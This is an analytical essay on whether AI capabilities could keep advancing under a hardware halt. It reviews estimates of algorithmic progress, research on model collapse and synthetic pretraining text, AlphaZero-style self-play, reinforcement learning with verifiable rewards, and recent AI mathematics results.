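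In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no measurable gain in training the small model but became important in large models short of memory. Josephson suggests that methods of this kind might account for about 99 percent of the cumulative gain, a rough estimate because the team did not test each method at several scales.

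None of these experiments contradicts Patel and Han's. Gundlach and colleagues kept the text the same and measured how well each design predicted it, so their results exclude any gain from better text. In a reply to Beren Millidge's essay, one of the paper's co-authors stressed that the team measured progress by loss, not by performance on tasks, and does not claim that better data explains the efficiency gains left unexplained.

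### Discoveries on frozen chips

Scale dependence would weaken algorithmic progress under a halt in two ways. First, existing methods would stop becoming more valuable. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a calculation based on the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which had a higher total of 21,400. With compute held at 10^18 operations, the total would have been only 155, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the switch to the transformer.

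An extreme case appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The usual model multiplies the quality of methods, A, by training compute, T, so better methods raise capability without limit even if T stays the same. The paper contrasts this with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where methods help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If T is frozen at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and further improvements in A add nothing. In such a world, progress after a halt would depend on how many methods suited to existing chips were still undiscovered.

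Compute also affects which methods researchers discover. A method that will be excellent in a large run may look mediocre or even harmful in a small one, so researchers may discard it. More compute makes such methods easier to recognize. As Forethought points out, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have weaker evidence about which methods improve with scale.

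Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though laboratories now do fewer runs near the largest size. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been vast resources a few years ago. This reply gives only limited support to the case for a halt, because laboratories would keep those chips and could go on finding methods that show their value at that scale. They would lose access only to methods that need more chips. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it.

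Some of the lost progress might also return later. A method found today might improve efficiency threefold at first and a hundredfold once much more compute is available. Laboratories that started adding hardware again after a halt could therefore benefit quickly from methods they had found during it. Filtering text, by contrast, seems to help most when compute is limited, so it would remain valuable during a halt, although the existing text would still limit the gains.

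Reinforcement learning might depend on scale too. A model that almost never solves a task receives almost no rewards to learn from, so the method works poorly on weak models. Forethought considers this dependence likely but finds no conclusive evidence. If most progress depends on scale, Davidson has good reason to doubt that a software intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed stock of chips.

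### How fast methods improve each year

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula, in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year, to results from more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95 percent interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of almost threefold a year. They count training on more text as scaling, and getting more from each token as algorithmic progress, whether the gain comes from a better method or better text.

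The estimate depends on the assumption that models from the same year use equally good methods. Parker Whitfill criticized that assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). If developers with smaller datasets tend to have better methods, the fitted formula understates the value of larger datasets and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. In Whitfill's first-pass calculation, the estimate overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, so efficiency would double about every six years instead of every eight months.

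In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced loss with a single scale of capability built from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family share the same algorithms and data, so differences in compute should explain differences in capability. They then counted as progress any improvement in newer models that compute could not explain. They estimated this progress at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50 depending largely on which Llama family they used.

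Better data counts as progress in this estimate too, but the team excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because counting only the small model's compute would make them look too efficient.

This estimate also bears on a halt, because it suggests that progress on fixed training compute would continue at about half its usual pace. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the team's capability scale, and better methods and data alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. But the calculation assumes that methods are equally valuable at every scale, which the team had too little data to test. Laboratories also developed those methods while their research compute was growing.

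Greenblatt similarly thinks that a model trained today with as much compute as GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would be somewhat better than GPT-4. By this estimate, about six years of better methods and data, without more compute, can match roughly three years of progress in the best models.

Anson Ho, who led the work on both estimates, has since raised his own. In his essay for Epoch AI on the least understood driver of AI progress, he guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2- to 50-fold. He counts better data and all training compute, including that used for reinforcement learning. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year. It follows the models that reached a given level of capability with the least compute so far, so it measures how quickly the compute needed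 to reproduce an existing capability falls. That can happen much faster than the most capable models improve.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Measure of capability | Does better data count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Almost 3-fold | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | Yes, if it lowers the loss |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Loss on one collection of web text | No |
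| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Ten easy benchmarks | Yes, and they also measure it separately |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 38 benchmarks on one scale | Yes, but without distilled models |
| Epoch AI essay | 10-fold | Overall judgment | Yes |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16- to 60-fold | Combined benchmark scores | Yes |

The estimates that include recent models and training after pretraining are the highest. The essay gives a reason to doubt that new algorithms alone could produce such rates. At tenfold a year, methods would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho concludes that better data and scale dependence are probably both important. He adds that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more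 easily than scale dependence does. Laboratories could have made such progress under a halt if they had enough research compute to find and prepare the data.

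## Experiments with training text written by models

Patel and Han thought that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little. Premise 3 of the argument from data is the stronger claim that text written by models cannot replace text written by people. Whether that is true depends on the kind of synthetic data, a term developers use for at least three things. In rewording, a model rewrites existing documents, for example by turning a forum thread into an encyclopedia article. In distillation, a weaker model learns from the output of a stronger one. In checked generation, a model produces something new, such as a proof or a program, and the developer keeps it only if it passes a check.

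The early research concerned a cruder practice, which is to train each model on the unselected output of the one before.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about training on model-generated text. They found that doing so indiscriminately causes irreversible defects, because the rarer parts of the original material disappear. They called this model collapse and observed it in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the two stages they described. In early collapse a model loses rare content, and in late collapse its output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original material.

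An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents. Of these, 900 cover common subjects, and the other 100 each record a different rare fact. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents by sampling from them.

1. Any given new document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recording a particular rare fact. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so about 63 of the 100 facts survive.
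2. The next model trains only on the new documents and cannot write about the 37 missing facts. Some of the surviving facts appear two or three times by luck, but those that appear once again run a 37 percent risk. About 47 survive.
3. About 27 facts are left after five rounds and 16 after ten.

Rare facts still take up about a tenth of the corpus on average, but the same few facts keep recurring. Sampling alone causes this loss of variety. Real models also make errors, and developers usually set them to favor likely wordings, which narrows the output further. If each generation keeps 90 percent of the previous generation's spread, about 35 percent of the original spread remains after ten generations.

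The outcome is different if the developer keeps the original 1,000 documents, because every rare fact then stays in the corpus however much generated text is added. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested this with models of 9 million to 125 million parameters and 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the team trained a fresh model either on that collection alone or on everything so far. The loss rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added them to the old ones. Using larger collections made up entirely of new stories slowed the rise but didn't stop it, so keeping the original stories mattered. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written those original stories.

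The team also proved a result for linear regression, a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the collection at that point, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. After ten rounds the two multipliers are 10 and 1.55.

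A multiplier of 1.55 still means that the generated data did harm. In this simple setting, keeping the original data limits the damage, but adding generated data never improves on using the original data alone. This helps explain why *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a gloomier conclusion. It proves that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. That proof compares training on a mixture with training on the same total amount of real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, so the two results can both be true. *Position* (2025) shows how much the dispute depends on what "model collapse" is taken to mean. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but it also constructs models that collapse anyway.

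### Slowing the decline

In *ForTIFAI* (2025, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which the original text does not survive. They took pretrained Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters and trained them further in six stages. Before each new stage, the latest model regenerated the entire previous training set, and the team added a fresh slice of human text. The share of human text fell from 100 percent to about 15 percent.

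The team noticed that a model assigns higher probabilities to its own output than to text it has not seen. Their remedy, truncated cross-entropy, skips every token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. Training then concentrates on the less predictable tokens, which are more likely to carry rare content.

Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports the study's headline result that models trained with the new method tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. That figure comes from a single test of how long a Llama model remembered facts from the first slice of text. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy fell below 75 percent, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, between the first and second rounds of regeneration. With the new method, this took three rounds. The study's conclusion gives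 a smaller factor, 1.7.

The results on broader benchmarks are less impressive. When trained on Wikipedia text, the Llama model's average score fell from 65.9 to 59.4 percent with ordinary training and from 67.8 to 61.1 percent with the new method. The new method gave higher scores throughout, but they fell just as much. On a mixture of Wikipedia text, mathematics problems and everyday reasoning, the score fell by 5.8 points with ordinary training and 5.1 with the new method.

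A laboratory can avoid most of this problem by keeping its old copies of human text. It can also check or correct generated text before training on it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) lists this among the remedies that can prevent collapse, but also cites a study in which selecting biased text made collapse faster. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world might be enough to prevent collapse.

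### Rewording the web

Synthetic text helps a developer who is short of text only if training on it works better than training on the same human text again. Developers already generate it in bulk. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the model Trinity Large, and about 6.5 trillion of them were reworded web text.

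Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the text came from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the rest by rewording Common Crawl pages or writing textbook chapters on topics drawn from them.

Models trained on one-third reworded text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone when the training dataset was large. Training on reworded text alone was no better than training on web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. Some of the speed-up may have come from cleaning up the text, because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered and the rewording put it in the clear style of Wikipedia. Better filtering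 might have given some of the same benefit.

Model-written textbooks probably gave poor results more because they weren't based on source documents than because of their style. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that rewriting real web documents in structured teaching formats works better than simply paraphrasing them. Its main experiments trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, and the main findings held for models with up to 6.2 billion parameters. Synthetic text raised benchmark scores by about five points, but the models still needed original web text for common sense and varied language.

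Unlike the experiments above, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) limited the supply of human text, giving a model with 300 million parameters only 200 million tokens of web text. The baseline was the best result the researchers could get by training on this text repeatedly, with the strong weight decay from their earlier work. Adding 32 rewordings of each document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much human text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this factor to 1.64. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

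If these factors held for the whole web, they would postpone a shortage of text by only seven to ten months, with pretraining compute growing fourfold a year. The compute at which text runs out grows with the square of the supply, so 1.48 to 1.80 times as much text would be enough for 2.2 to 3.2 times as much compute.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, used a method less like paraphrase. They found pairs of related documents in a fixed corpus, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trained a model to write the second document when given the first. They then gave the model documents from throughout the corpus and had it write new, related ones. Given a forum thread about coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines.

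They tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, using 200 billion training tokens but only 10 billion tokens of distinct human text. Training on that text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7 percent on six question-answering benchmarks. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens added 2.3 points, and replacing all of it with fresh human text added 5.5. The synthetic text gave 42 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much human text. In a larger run, with a trillion training tokens and 50 billion distinct ones, it gave 48 percent of the benefit of having about ten times as much human text, although both gains were smaller (0.8 points from synthetic text and 1.7 from human text). In that run, 8.7 percent of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8 percent of the real ones.

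Adding more synthetic text stops helping at different points:

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Best amount of synthetic text | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, reworded pages | 200 million to 1 billion | About 30 percent | Higher loss, and larger models tolerate less |
| Kang and colleagues, textbook chapters | 1 billion | 33 percent was the best share in the long runs | At 67 percent, worse than web text alone |
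| Yang and colleagues, 200 billion training tokens | 3 billion | 75 billion tokens (37.5 percent) | Lower scores on most question-answering benchmarks at 100 billion |
| Yang and colleagues, a trillion training tokens | 3 billion | 125 billion tokens (12.5 percent) | Worse on almost every benchmark at 250 billion |
| Kim and colleagues, simple rewording | 300 million | 32 versions of each document | A plateau, with no sign of harm |

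A hardware halt would hardly restrict this kind of data production, because small models do it well. Yang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model generated 8,300 tokens a second on one Nvidia B200 chip. At that speed, generating 8 trillion tokens would take about 270,000 chip-hours, or a little over a day on 10,000 chips.

### Copying a stronger model

Many rewording experiments also involve distillation. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to reword their documents. Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million that the student received, so the rewordings could contain knowledge that those 200 million tokens did not. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, partly because synthetic text helped more capable students even more.

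Other results support them. If the student were mainly absorbing its teacher's knowledge, a stronger teacher should help. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found that, for most kinds of rewording, generators larger than about a billion parameters didn't help further. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) is a partial exception. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned from a small set of documents, a 70-billion-parameter generator improved results by 4.5 percent on average for methods that write new documents, but by only 0.1 percent for questions and answers. With either generator, adding more text eventually stopped helping.

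The experiment by Yang and colleagues is the cleanest, because the model that wrote the training text was the same size as the model trained on it and learned from the same documents. The only outside help came from a small model that helped find pairs of related documents.

Deliberate distillation can be much more effective. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which distilled text was seven times as effective as real text, but note that student models soon level off at their teacher's ability. Distillation could therefore keep helping weaker laboratories catch up and improving small models during a halt. It cannot by itself improve the strongest model, which has no stronger model to copy.

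### What information theory rules out

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to support premise 3. Let X be the facts about the world, Y the human corpus and Z any text that a model produces from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However a model rewrites the corpus, the result cannot hold more information about the world than the corpus does. Collapse is what happens when a closed loop keeps losing some of that information.

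The theorem doesn't account for the work of extracting information. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so writing them beside it adds no information in the theorem's sense, but a student who cannot factor large numbers still learns something. Similarly, Yang and colleagues mention that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A, so a document that states the reverse can teach it something the corpus already implied. They attribute their gains to relations between documents that ordinary pretraining misses because it treats each document separately.

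Kim and colleagues found further evidence that the form of the text matters. Their megadocs worked slightly better when the original document came after its rewordings than when it came first. They suspect that reconstructing a detailed original from looser versions is harder and teaches the model more. Rewording, then, adds computation that makes existing information easier to learn. The information in the corpus limits how much this can help, which fits the plateau at 32 rewordings.

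The theorem also assumes that Z depends on nothing except Y. Distillation violates that assumption because the teacher's output also depends on the teacher's own training data. This adds information that is new to the student, though not to the laboratory that built the teacher.

An outside check can add information that nobody had. Suppose the corpus leaves 16 equally likely answers to a chemistry question, and a laboratory test finds the right one. The test supplies log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about the world, and a model trained on the result can give an answer that no one had written down. Checking a proof by computer, in principle, adds computation but no new facts, because the proof's validity follows from rules already in the corpus. The proof can still be new to everyone, because people have worked out only a small part of what those rules imply. Models can therefore train on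 computer-checked answers in mathematics and programming without people having to write them. But no rule implies what customers will want, so Reed's example still requires data from the world.

### Pretraining without human text

No experiment in this literature shows that a model of the largest size could be trained without human text. Kang and colleagues came closest when they trained models only on reworded pages. Their models with a billion parameters did about as well as models trained on web text, but they projected worse results for larger models. The reworded pages also took their content from human documents, and the model that reworded them had learned to write from human text. A real test would have to exclude human writing from the training of the model that produces the text as well, and it is hard to see how that model would learn a human language.

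Premise 3 does not need such an extreme test, since a laboratory can keep the text it has. It is not yet known how far a fixed human corpus can go when models keep adding to it at full scale. Kang and colleagues studied a single round of generation and write that their trends need checking in models with over 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues also trained on synthetic text from one round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues and the *ForTIFAI* team ran many rounds, but with small models and little or no selection of the generated text. Nobody has repeatedly generated text, checked it and trained on it at the largest scale while keeping the human corpus fixed. Nearly all the results also rest on loss or fairly simple benchmarks, which would not show whether a model trained this way could do research that its sources could not.

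## Experiments with self-play and automatically checked answers

The experiments on synthetic text rarely used outside checks, but researchers working on games and reasoning have relied on them for about a decade. Their results test a view that Timothy Lee and Dearnaley held in different forms: that a system trained on human examples levels off at about human ability.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

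The board game Go is so subtle that nobody managed to write good rules of thumb for a computer to follow. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how programs instead had to learn the game, at first from databases of human games. DeepMind began by training AlphaGo's neural network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between people, until it predicted the human player's next move 57 percent of the time. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it toward the moves that led to wins. The adjusted network won more than 80 percent of its games against the one that only imitated people. With the addition of a search through possible continuations, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

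A learner raised on human examples had therefore passed the best people, though imitation alone had not taken it there. The next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It started with random moves, knew only the rules, and improved by repeating a loop:

1. The network takes a position and gives a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
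2. A search explores 1,600 continuations, mostly those the network rates as promising. The share of the search spent on each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own, because they reflect what happens later in the game.
3. The program picks its move using π and continues against itself until the rules decide the winner. The result z is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum runs over the legal moves. The first term pulls the forecast toward the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search.
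5. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games.

The network learns to produce in one step what previously took a search, and the next search starts from that better guess. The finished system still relied heavily on search. It reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, but its network without search reached only 3,055.

DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The resulting program, AlphaZero, dropped some of the remaining adaptations to Go, such as using the board's symmetry.

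| System | Human games used | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Yes | Fan Hui | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | No | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | AlphaGo Master, a later version that used human games | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | No | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 60–40 |
| AlphaZero, chess | No | Stockfish, a leading chess program | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
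| AlphaZero, shogi | No | Elmo, a leading shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |

DeepMind had also improved the network's design, so the 100–0 result doesn't show how much the human games had limited AlphaGo. A cleaner comparison trained two copies of the new design, one on human players' moves and the other through self-play. The copy trained on human moves was better at predicting professionals' moves, and at first it also played better. The self-taught copy overtook it within 24 hours of training, which shows that in Go, human examples helped at first but were not necessary.

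Chess programmers objected that DeepMind had run Stockfish with unfavorable settings. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, with settings closer to what they wanted, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero did not win by calculating faster.

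Three features of these games made this possible. The rules are exact, so a program can simulate the game perfectly. Every finished game has a clear result, so nobody has to judge the play. Simulation is also fast enough that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Self-play also means the learner always faces an opponent of equal strength, so it can learn from both wins and losses.

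Generating the data still takes computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 newer ones to train the network on them. When a program can produce and score its own examples, chip time limits how much data it has.

### Training language models on checked answers

Language models can learn in a similar way through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The model writes several solutions to a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

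A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely. Developers sometimes add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior.

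The model doesn't need a human-written solution to copy, so it can discover a method that its developers do not know, as long as they can recognize the right answer. But if all eight solutions in a group are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has an 8 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution in a group of eight.

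Each attempt also teaches the model little. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, even if the solution is 10,000 tokens long, and about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds once in 100 attempts. Pretraining provides a correct answer for every token. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a lot of chip time and problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. AlphaZero got a suitable level of difficulty automatically by playing against itself, but someone has to find suitable problems for a language model.

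### How much human data remained

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration of this method. It applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. This training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero and raised the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems across two papers, from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. Using the most common of 64 answers to each problem, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 86.7 percent. During training, the model's solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

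DeepSeek removed human-written solutions from the second stage of training, but human data remained elsewhere. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and the reinforcement learning used collections of problems with known answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For its main release, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples.

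*Absolute Zero* (2025) removed the human-written problems as well. One model invents programming tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to check that it works, is safe, and always gives the same output. The tasks are of three kinds: predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that gives a certain output, and reconstructing the program from examples of what it does.

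The model also earns a reward for inventing tasks of the right difficulty. If it solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, or zero if it never solves the task. Difficult but solvable tasks therefore get the highest reward, which partly replaces the well-matched opponent in self-play.

The team applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained for programming. Its average score on three programming benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent. On six mathematics benchmarks it rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although the model had practiced only on programs. Larger models improved more, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points for 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

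Despite the "zero" in their names, both language systems began as pretrained models, whereas AlphaZero began with random parameters. Two Go players that move at random still finish a game, and one of them wins, so learning can start at once. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10^94 chance of writing a particular 20-token program, so it would almost never earn a reward. These experiments show that models can improve without new human examples, but not that the method works without a human corpus to start from.

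### New abilities or hidden ones

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model already learned in pretraining, its gains might end once it has brought everything out. Researchers have tried to settle this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability q on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

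An invented example shows why k matters. Suppose a pretrained model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 percent of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 54 percent and the original model 2 percent. With 100 attempts, the trained model still scores only 60 percent, while the original model scores 87 percent. Training has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

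In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models on several mathematics benchmarks when given only a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models consistently caught up and then did better. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, however, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

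One objection is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of hitting the right answer to any given problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a solution only if its reasoning is also correct. On that measure, trained models did better than base models at every value of k. This result weakens the original finding, but lucky guesses do not fully explain it. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' rare successes and found sound reasoning in most of them, and guessing is much less likely to produce a working program.

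Another objection is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The model learned to solve some kinds of problem that the base model had failed to solve in every attempt the team gave it. It improved most where the base model had been weakest. The two findings could both be right, since a base model trained on a great deal of mathematics may have little left to learn from competition problems.

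*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reviews both sides and concludes that the usual recipe mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. It also considers the recipe unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. Morris and colleagues (2026), cited in the revised version of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), suggest that the training activates or rearranges latent abilities more than it adds knowledge. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the lack of reward on problems the model never solves. It argues that a curriculum can provide enough structure for the model to start learning from these problems and move beyond its original range.

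The distinction between new and hidden abilities becomes less clear when k is large. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. In practice, the number of attempts it needs matters. If training raises the probability of a correct solution from one in a million to one in two, the original model would need about 700,000 attempts to do as well as the trained model does in one, so for practical purposes the trained model would have a new ability.

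Hidden abilities would not have to stop at human level either. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that surprised the professionals watching. DeepMind found that AlphaGo's network for imitating human players gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose that move. AlphaGo needed search and self-play to recognize that the move was good. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about current training, pretraining can give a model the parts of a solution that no person has put together.

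### GPT-4o and o3

The published experiments mostly use small models, but figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show how much this kind of training can add in large ones. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, and score 130, 133 and 140.

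On Epoch AI's own version of the index, o3 scores 147, so the two versions are close. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. At the slower rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

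The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that progress stops when a model no longer gets better at predicting human text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to work done after pretraining. But the comparison doesn't show whether the added abilities were new. The same numbers also fit Pachocki's view that later techniques mostly harness the intelligence from pretraining.

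It also doesn't separate better training from longer thinking. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and GPT-4o usually does not. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from letting models use these longer chains well. He finds some improvement at a fixed answer length, but too little to drive AI progress. If he is right, more future gains will require extra chip time for every answer, not only a larger training run. A hardware halt would then limit how many people could use the most capable settings, even if laboratories could still train the models.

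### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Competition problems have answers that people already know. Open research problems are a better test of whether a model can go beyond its training text, because that text contains no solution to copy.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Most of the results are general proofs, and only about a fifth are counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases.

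OpenAI released 722 papers, and about 45 percent of them came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The theorem and every step of its proof must be written in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Because of errors in some proofs, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

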